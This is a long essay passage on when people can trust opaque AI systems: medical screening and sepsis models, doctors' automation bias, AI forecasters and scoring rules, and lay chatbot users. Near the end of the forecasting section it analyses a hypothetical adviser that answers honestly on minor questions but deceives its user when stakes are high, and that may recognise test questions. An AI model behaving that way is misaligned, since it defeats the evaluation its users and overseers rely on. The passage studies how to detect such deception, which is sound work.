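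Transpara is a neural network trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, and its maker keeps the details of the training data private, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It is much more opaque than Epic's original program, which used a fairly simple formula to add up weighted facts about the patient, but the evidence for relying on Transpara is far better.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, in groups of almost equal size. The rate of false positives, in which a woman returns for more tests but does not have cancer, was about the same. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

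A program could find more cancers of one kind and miss more of another, so the trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to be aggressive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the final count as 82 with AI support and 93 without. Adding these to the cancers found at screening shows what share screening caught:

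338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI support

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without it

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to show that AI support would not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result narrowly met that goal, but it did not prove that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

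Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI support, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those (*overdiagnosis*) exposes women to treatment they don't need. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The trial also tested only one program in one country, and at least one radiologist read every scan, so its results don't support screening without radiologists.

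### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism, which Koskinen criticises, is the philosophical theory that best fits the MASAI evidence. It holds that people may rely on an opaque program if they have good evidence that it is usually right. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue for it in *Grounds for Trust*. They point out that nobody can go through every step of a long computation, so nobody would be justified in believing the result if only those steps could justify it.

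Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory from simulations to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time. Durán means that it would usually be right over a suitable range of cases, not just that it has been right so far. He sorts the signs of reliability, which he calls *reliability indicators*, into three types. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes them roughly as follows:

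- technical performance, including how well people designed, built and maintained the system;
- scientific practice, such as whether the system draws on established theory and whether experts in the field have assessed its results;
- social acceptance, meaning the processes by which different communities come to accept the system and its outputs.

Durán uses a notorious example to show that technical performance is not enough to justify believing a system's output. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it reached an AUC of about 0.95. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán holds that, however accurate the network was, they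 had no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face.

That conclusion fits poorly with his definition, because a network that was right about most people it might be used on would count as reliable. Durán's better objection, which he raises only in a footnote, is that the accuracy might not hold for a larger and more varied set of people. Without an established link between faces and crime, good results on 1,850 photographs are weak evidence about everyone else.

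The Epic model shows that the other indicators can mislead too. In 2019 a hospital could have cited the developer's test results, a standard statistical method and the approval of hundreds of other hospitals. But the test used a poor answer key, and many of those hospitals had probably relied on the same test, so their approval added little. An independent test on patients should count for much more than the other indicators.

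### Drugs that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already works much as computational reliabilism recommends. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure how it works. Meanwhile, some treatments that made sense in theory turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that showing a medical AI system to be accurate through careful tests matters more than being able to explain its results.

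This argument applies only to AI that has been properly tested. AI-supported screening has been tested in a randomised trial, as a new drug would be. The case for even the improved sepsis model is weaker, because Wong, Currey and colleagues measured how well it predicts sepsis, not whether fewer patients die when hospitals use it.

A lithium tablet is also the same in every hospital, while a program depends on the data each hospital gives it. The new sepsis model cannot make accurate predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and some hospitals get blood counts faster than others. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and before any blood count was available, compared with about 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The results of a software trial in one city may therefore apply less well to patients in another than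 the results of a drug trial usually do.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with surgeons instead, much as Ross compares them with licensed doctors. A surgeon passes examinations, practises under supervision in a particular specialty, and can lose her licence if her results are bad. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI systems, with permission for one specific use at a time, someone responsible, and rules fixed in advance for withdrawing the system. This comparison suits software better than London's because surgeons, like programs, can do well at one task and badly at another that looks similar.

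### Accurate on average

The strongest objection to relying on a tested but opaque program is that its overall accuracy may not apply to the patient in front of the doctor. Suppose that a program is right for 95% of patients. Of these patients, 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the program is right for only 70% of group B. If *a* is its accuracy for group A, then

0.9 × *a* + 0.1 × 70% = 95%

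so *a* = 88% / 0.9, or about 97.8%. Out of 1,000 patients, the program is wrong about 20 of the 900 in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B. One tenth of the patients suffer three fifths of the errors.

A doctor should use the 95% figure if she doesn't know which group a patient belongs to, and the figure for that group, 97.8% or 70%, if she does. The difference can change what she does. Suppose she orders a second test whenever the chance of error is above 10%. If she relies on the overall figure, she will skip the second test for everyone, including the patients in group B, who have a 30% chance of a wrong result.

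Something similar happens with the new Epic model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it on 198,494 patient visits in the Mass General Brigham health system. The overall AUC was 0.89, but it was only 0.75 among all patients admitted through the emergency department. It was 0.74 among the 1,245 patients whom emergency staff had rated most urgent, who had the least time to spare and 18% of whom had sepsis. The overall figure is higher because about two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. Giving these people lower scores than the seriously ill raises the AUC a lot, but doctors can usually tell the two groups apart without help.

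Every patient also belongs to many groups. A 70-year-old woman with lymphoma in a rural hospital is a woman, a cancer patient, a rural patient and so on, and the program's accuracy may differ for each group. This is the *reference-class problem*, and Croesus met a simple form of it when he tested the oracles. A doctor can use the program's accuracy for the narrowest group that fits the patient, but narrow groups contain few people. If testers have found only 20 patients like this one, and the program was right about 14, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The doctor therefore has to choose between a precise figure for patients in general and a less precise one for patients like hers.

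### Testing the program on the right patients

Testers can reduce the problem by reporting results separately for each group that might differ. Wong, Currey and colleagues did this by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group in which the new sepsis model performed much better or worse than the group's sepsis rate would predict. Such tests can find only the differences that testers look for. They also need to compare predictions with the right outcome. Sánchez describes a program that accurately predicted patients' medical costs and used those predictions to choose who received extra care. But hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. Comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have revealed this problem.

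Hospitals can also test a program on their own patients. The original sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the model's AUC ranged across studies from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. To catch 60% of cases with the new model, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

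Some programs do work well at different hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, found that a rival model, Sepsis Watch, had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites. But a hospital cannot know in advance that a program will work there. Mass General Brigham sensibly ran Epic's new model for more than five months, recording the scores without showing them to doctors, before deciding whether to use them.

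A hospital has to keep checking a program after adopting it, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Companies seldom plan for these checks. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. Only 9% of the documents included a study to follow the device's performance after release.

Monitoring a program in use is also harder than testing it silently. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm. An alert can also lead a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture that she would otherwise have skipped. The patient may then meet the official criteria for sepsis partly because of the alert, which would make the program look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this second effect could have inflated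 their results. They would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

### Is the doctor's review a real check?

Many people assume that these weaknesses matter less if a doctor makes the final decision. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma took this position when they applied computational reliabilism to medicine in 2021. Ganapini (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explains their view by separating two meanings of trust. A doctor may be justified in believing what a reliable program reports, but needs more justification to act on it, because the stakes are higher and the doctor may know things about the patient that the program does not. Durán and Jongsma therefore think doctors should assess a program's recommendations rather than follow them blindly.

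Experiments show that doctors often don't manage this. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The researchers gave them six written cases, along with suggestions from a language model that they could consult when they chose. They randomly assigned each physician to receive either the unchanged suggestions or a version with serious errors inserted in three of the cases. Those who received the faulty version reasoned less accurately. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it clearly did not fully protect them from the errors.

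An experiment with 27 radiologists shows more clearly how large the effect can be. They rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they thought came from a new AI program. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
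| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates held in practice and a program misread 50 scans in 1,000, an inexperienced radiologist would leave about 40 of the errors uncorrected and a very experienced one about 27. The true numbers are probably lower, because no real patient was at risk in the experiment and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of programs in clinical use. Still, a review that corrects a fifth of the errors is a poor check, and a hospital that assumed its doctors would catch most of them would badly overestimate its safety.

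Doctors can also be misled when a program reports nothing. Sánchez reports that in a small study, ten British screening radiologists typically found 71% of a set of cancers on their own, but only 39% when they used a program that had missed them. Similarly, reviewing sepsis alerts more carefully would not have helped the patients in Michigan for whom the program raised none. An individual doctor could not easily have noticed how many patients the program missed, because she sees one patient at a time.

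Doctors still do better with AI at some tasks. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with it, and in a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors with AI support found precancerous growths in 55% of patients, compared with 40% without it. In these tasks, the program marks a spot that the doctor can look at. Checking a suggested diagnosis takes much more work. When 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The doctors' own judgment seems to have removed most of the benefit of using a more accurate program, although nobody measured why.

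Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat a doctor and a program as one process, because a doctor using a program may perform differently from the program alone. They ask for evidence that this combined process is reliable at a particular task. By this standard, separate good records for the doctor and the program should not reassure a patient much. MASAI is strong evidence because it tested doctors and the program together.

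A doctor's review is a better check if she reaches her own view before she sees the program's. Otherwise her agreement may just reflect what she has read. But this takes time, and saving time is often why the hospital bought the program. Doctors may also lose the skill they need to check the program. When working without AI, experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres began using AI routinely, and in 22% afterwards. The study only compared the three months before with the three months after, so something else may explain the fall.

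### Whether explanations help

A doctor might check a program more effectively if it gave reasons. LIME, a common method for supplying them, builds a simple model that imitates the program on cases similar to the patient's. If a program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

Such an explanation is an approximation computed afterwards, and it can be wrong about how the program reached its answer. Sánchez notes that small changes in the input can alter the explanation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A convincing explanation may therefore make doctors more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the evidence for this is still limited. As with AlphaFold2, even an accurate explanation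 shows only what the program relied on, not whether that was a good reason. Even if Wu and Zhang had shown exactly which facial features their network used, it would have been no more reasonable to call anyone a criminal.

Explanations can still help people spot a bad reason for an answer. If doctors had seen that a sepsis score was high mainly because they had just ordered antibiotics, they could have worked out that they had learned nothing new from the alert. Testers may be able to use explanations better than a doctor on a ward, because they can look for the same fault in thousands of cases and find out how much it matters.

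## AI forecasters: judging an adviser by its record

A doctor can often check a program's diagnosis by ordering another test, but a bank that must act in June on a forecast of September's interest rates can't check the forecast in time. It can look at the forecaster's track record instead. AI systems now have such records, and in 2026 the best of them matched professional human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

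### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain may have been good even if the day stays dry, so testers have to average over many days. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with people, *superforecasters* (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121.

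The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *q* but reports *x*, she should expect an average penalty of

*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = (*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *x* = *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the predictions come true. Foster and Vohra's survey of the mathematics, *Calibration* (2011), quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on poorly calibrated pundits. Optimists gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% came true, while pessimists gave bleak ones a 70% chance, and only 12% came true.

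A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose three people forecast the chance of rain for the same ten days, and it rains on five of those days.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% every day (5 of 10 wet) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% on five days (4 wet), 20% on five days (1 wet) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 100% on Ben's 80% days, 0% on his 20% days | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

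When Ben forecasts 80%, the four wet days score 0.2² = 0.04 each and the dry one scores 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. His 20% days also average 0.16. The Brier score is the sum of the other two columns. The calibration error is the squared gap between a forecast and the actual share of wet days. Carla's is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. *Refinement* measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast, and lower is better. For Ben and Carla it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

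Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone plan a picnic. Carla separates wet days from dry ones as well as Ben does, but her probabilities are too extreme. A user who noticed this could read her 100% as 80%. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score rather than by calibration, because a forecaster can always make her calibration error as small as she likes.

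Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Someone who only forecasts whether the sun will rise can score close to 0, so a fair comparison of two forecasters requires that they answer the same questions.

### AI against people in 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup that both people and AI systems can enter. In the spring of 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI from the startup Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that entrants forecast things such as the price of Brent crude oil, and that those who stayed closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less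 than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professionals and a team of ten bots. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the bot team by its members' results on the other questions, so that lucky answers to those 99 could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

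On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of b/p, where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest scores on 1 December.

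| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last margin follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. Either team could still be about six points better, so the summer result does not prove that they are equally good. The bots' improvement over the year is much clearer. They gained almost 20 points, about 3.7 times the standard error of the difference, though the questions differed.

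The professionals still have an edge as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring. The result also applies only to the best bots, because a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. An ordinary chatbot may not forecast as well as the winners, although Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind.

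In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on different questions. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this estimate and points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but it also raises a more general problem. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994.

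An AI that repeats the market price will earn an excellent record but tell its users nothing they could not have looked up. When the Financial Times compared an AI system with markets on US interest-rate decisions, the AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Some bots do seem to add something to the market price. Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch bets only where its AI disagrees with the market, and that it had made 6% on $100,000 since June. That is encouraging, but the record covers only three months.

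### How many questions a record needs

Suppose that a company's current adviser is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and a new one may be right on 80%. The company wants at most a 5% chance of switching to an adviser that is really no better than 70%, and an 80% chance of switching if the new one really is right 80% of the time. The number of questions it needs is

*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7))² ≈ 119

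where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 120 questions, the company should switch if the new adviser gets at least 93 right. With only 50, about as many as in a Metaculus Cup, it would have to require 41, and an adviser that is really right 80% of the time would fall short more than half the time.

Smaller differences take far more questions to detect. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 440. If the company also doesn't know how good its current adviser is, and tests the two on different questions, it needs about 230 questions for each adviser to detect a gap between 70% and 80%.

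These figures are correct only if each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. One unexpected recession may ruin forecasts about inflation, house prices and the next election. If 120 questions fall into 12 groups of ten, and the answers in each group are either all right or all wrong, they provide about as much evidence as 12 independent questions. Testing many advisers at once causes a different problem. If each of 274 bots were right 70% of the time, about 12 would get 93 or more out of 120 by luck. It therefore matters that Metaculus picked its bot team on one set of questions and tested it on another.

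For a critical task, the user may want to know how often the adviser fails rather than whether it beats a rival. Suppose that it has answered *n* questions without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 answers without a failure, the user can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%, and after 1,000 that it is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million clean answers. The approximation breaks down for very small samples, but the exact formula shows that Croesus, after one correct reply from Delphi, could rule out only failure rates above 95%.

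### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster can look like an expert without trying to be right. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can become almost perfectly calibrated, whatever the weather turns out to be, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

The randomness is essential because, without it, an opponent who controls the weather and can predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. It would then rain on every day with a 40% forecast and on none with a 60% forecast, so the forecaster's calibration would be terrible. If the forecaster picks the number partly by chance, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing the forecast.

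Foster and Vohra's survey proves the theorem by treating it as a game:

1. Fix the number of days, and allow only forecasts that are multiples of 1/*k*, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on when *k* is 10.
2. Suppose that the opponent had to announce a plan for the weather in advance, possibly a random one. The forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day from the plan and report it, rounded. Over enough days these forecasts would be well calibrated, so the forecaster has a good answer to every plan.
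3. The *minimax theorem* applies to games between two players with opposite interests and a finite number of strategies. It implies that a player who can do well against any announced plan also has one random strategy that does equally well without hearing the plan.
4. So there is a single random strategy that keeps the expected calibration error to 1/*k* or less, whatever the weather.

This gives an ignorant forecaster Ann's calibration, but not Ben's ability to tell wet days from dry ones. A tester who also checks calibration separately on even-numbered days, or on days that follow rain, can still be fooled. Foster and Vohra describe a later proof that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer could run, all at the same time.

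Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to tests in general. His theorem has four assumptions:

- the tester reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days;
- the verdict depends only on the forecasts and on what happened;
- a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will very probably pass, whatever process produces the weather;
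- the ignorant forecaster knows the test and can randomise.

Under these assumptions, an ignorant forecaster can pass with the same high probability as a true expert. Much as before, if the opponent announced a plan, the forecaster could report the true probabilities and would very probably pass, by the third assumption. A minimax theorem then implies that some random strategy works without the announcement. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the tester picks it from a known set of tests that true experts pass, because a random choice among such tests is itself a test that true experts pass.

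Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, removed the fixed deadline and showed that a test can resist an ignorant forecaster only if its verdict uses predictions about situations that have not yet arisen when the tester rejects the forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that uses such predictions. The expert must provide a complete theory at the start, giving a probability of rain after every possible sequence of earlier days, including sequences that never occur. No human forecaster could write down such a theory. A tester with a frozen copy of an AI system could at least ask it about many imaginary histories, but Foster and Vohra warn that an ignorant forecaster may survive a related test for an extremely long time.

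### Comparing experts and limiting theories

These theorems concern a tester who judges one forecaster alone, against a pass mark, and assumes nothing about how the world works. They do not suggest that Metaculus's bots got their scores by clever guessing. A low Brier score is not enough for such a tester, because she does not know how predictable the weather is. Ben's 0.16 may be the best possible score, or a real expert might have scored 0.05.

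She learns more by comparing forecasters. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that groups days with the same combination of forecasts and checks each expert's calibration within each group. It rained on four of the five days when Ann forecast 50% and Ben forecast 80%. If that pattern continues, Ann fails and Ben passes. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. If such an expert takes part, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only for a set of weather processes that is small in a technical sense.

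Another method compares the probability each forecaster gave to everything that happened. Over the ten days, Ben's probabilities multiply to 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, and Ann's to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. Ben is ahead by about 7 to 1, and after 50 days like these he would be ahead by about 15,000 to 1. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus's head-to-head score averages the logarithms of the same ratios.

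Comparison works only if the ignorant forecaster cannot predict what the expert will say. Foster and Vohra point out that if the ignorant forecaster knows a rival's method and how the tester will compare them, she again faces a known test and can game it. Metaculus was right to hide the professionals' forecasts, both for this reason and to prevent copying. Even the winner of a comparison may know very little. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that when none of the forecasters knows the truth, each can still pass a test meant to pick out the one who does. A user who has to rely on somebody may only need to know which adviser is better, but a comparison does not show that any of them is good.

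A tester can also make an assumption about how outcomes arise. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) presents a test that ignorant forecasters cannot game when the order of outcomes carries no information, as with faulty parts from a stable machine. In another test that Foster and Vohra describe, the expert must name a date by which she will have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies precisely. This test works if people can learn the process from data. But a true expert may fail if the world does not fit the tester's assumption, and wars and elections probably fit worse than machine parts do.

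Limits on computing power also offer some protection, because a strategy for cheating may require too much computation to carry out. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by finding the factors of large numbers, which is thought to be impractical. This is less reassuring when the forecaster has far more computing power than the tester, as an AI company usually does. Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

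### From months to decades

Nearly all the evidence about AI forecasters comes from questions that resolve quickly. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Governments and companies often need forecasts for years ahead, and accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. In a 2015 study, superforecasters distinguished what would happen from what would not about as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, although AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

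If a tester asked an AI 120 questions today about events ten years away, she would have her results in 2036, when nobody would have used that AI for years. She could instead remove everything an AI knows about recent decades and ask it to forecast what happened in them. Companies already do something similar over shorter periods, by giving their bots old data and asking about events that have since happened. The results mean little if the model retains any trace of the outcomes from its training.

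The Forecasting Research Institute tried the slower method with people. In 2022 it gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions resolved by mid-2025. Their records therefore give little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for the rest of the century.

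A good short-term record may not even carry over to other short-term questions. Astral Codex Ten describes a test from about a year ago in which AI systems did significantly worse on *conditional* questions, such as how a policy would change crime rates if a city adopted it. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, and by the end of September it had solved one. A single such miss proves little, since one in twenty 5% forecasts should come true. A run of misses in the same direction is more worrying, though it may reflect a single mistaken belief about AI rather than many separate errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI's calibration will extend to vaguer, more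 distant questions. (Questions that never resolve leave no record at all.)

Forecasters of rare events are even harder to judge by their records. If the true yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, a forecaster who puts it at 1% and one who puts it at 0.1% will have expected Brier scores that differ by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, which is too small to detect in any realistic record. Yet an insurer who believed the second forecaster would charge a tenth of the right premium. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 300 years without the catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 1%, assuming the chance stays the same throughout.

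### When the stakes change

Foster and Vohra explain that fund managers can use complex financial contracts to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a very large loss. Suppose a fund earns a steady profit by, in effect, selling insurance against a crash that has a 5% chance of happening each year. The chance that it gets through ten years without a loss is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Most such funds would show ten good years, and investors who judged them by those years would put in more money even though the danger had not changed.

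An adviser that relies on other forecasts can have a similar weakness without anyone intending it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market forecasts swung sharply towards an end to US interest rate rises. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. An AI that follows the market would have as good a record as the superforecasters in calm months, but it would repeat the market's mistake in a crisis, when the forecast matters most.

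The hardest case is an adviser that answers honestly when little is at stake but deceives its user when it has enough to gain. Suppose a user thinks there is a 2% chance that her adviser is like this, and it then answers 1,000 minor questions correctly. An honest adviser of the same ability would have done the same, so the record leaves the chance at 2%. If she then relies on it for a decision where deception would cost her $1 million, her expected loss from deception is $20,000. Using the 3/*n* rule, she would have estimated a failure rate below 0.3% and an expected loss of at most $3,000. But the rule applies only if the new question is like the old ones in every way that affects the answer, and the higher stakes could change this adviser's answer.

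She could learn more by including some test questions that look equally important, whose answers she knows and the adviser does not. If the adviser deceived her whenever it failed to recognise a test, and had a 50% chance of recognising each one, its chance of passing all ten tests would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If it had a 90% chance of recognising each one, its chance of passing would be about 35%. An adviser that recognised every test would always pass, and it is hard to write a test that convincingly imitates a decision about whether to go to war.

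## Chatbots and lay users: the signs people go by

A tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit asks a chatbot whether she can get it back. It replies within seconds with several clear paragraphs that name a statute. She can't tell whether they are right, and unlike a bank choosing a forecaster, she has no scored record of how the chatbot does on questions like hers. A lawyer could check the answer, but people often ask chatbots because they can't easily get a lawyer. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about an expert, and she has little beyond one of them, the chatbot's own argument.

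Many lay users trust what chatbots tell them. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the public, between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted chatbots' information at least somewhat on each of five topics, including law and health.

A chatbot's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well its users do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used any other source they liked. The models were older, but the problem is partly communication, which a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily solve.

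### Fluency, length and confidence

People often prefer a chatbot's advice to an expert's. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer when they didn't know which had written it. People can also rate AI advice highly when it is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 people judged answers to medical questions and rated the AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as highly as doctors' answers.

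An answer that reads well and keeps to the point is not much more likely to be correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. The models wrote out answers to 737 of these, and other AI models scored those answers against reference answers from legal experts. The models' average relevance scores were between 0.73 and 0.82 out of 1, but none averaged above 0.45 for correctness, a strict measure that also penalises omissions. Across 11,055 answers, the correlation between relevance and correctness was only 0.08.

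Length was a slightly better sign, with a correlation of 0.21, though readers give it too much weight. Longer answers score higher partly because they have more chances to include the points the scorers want.

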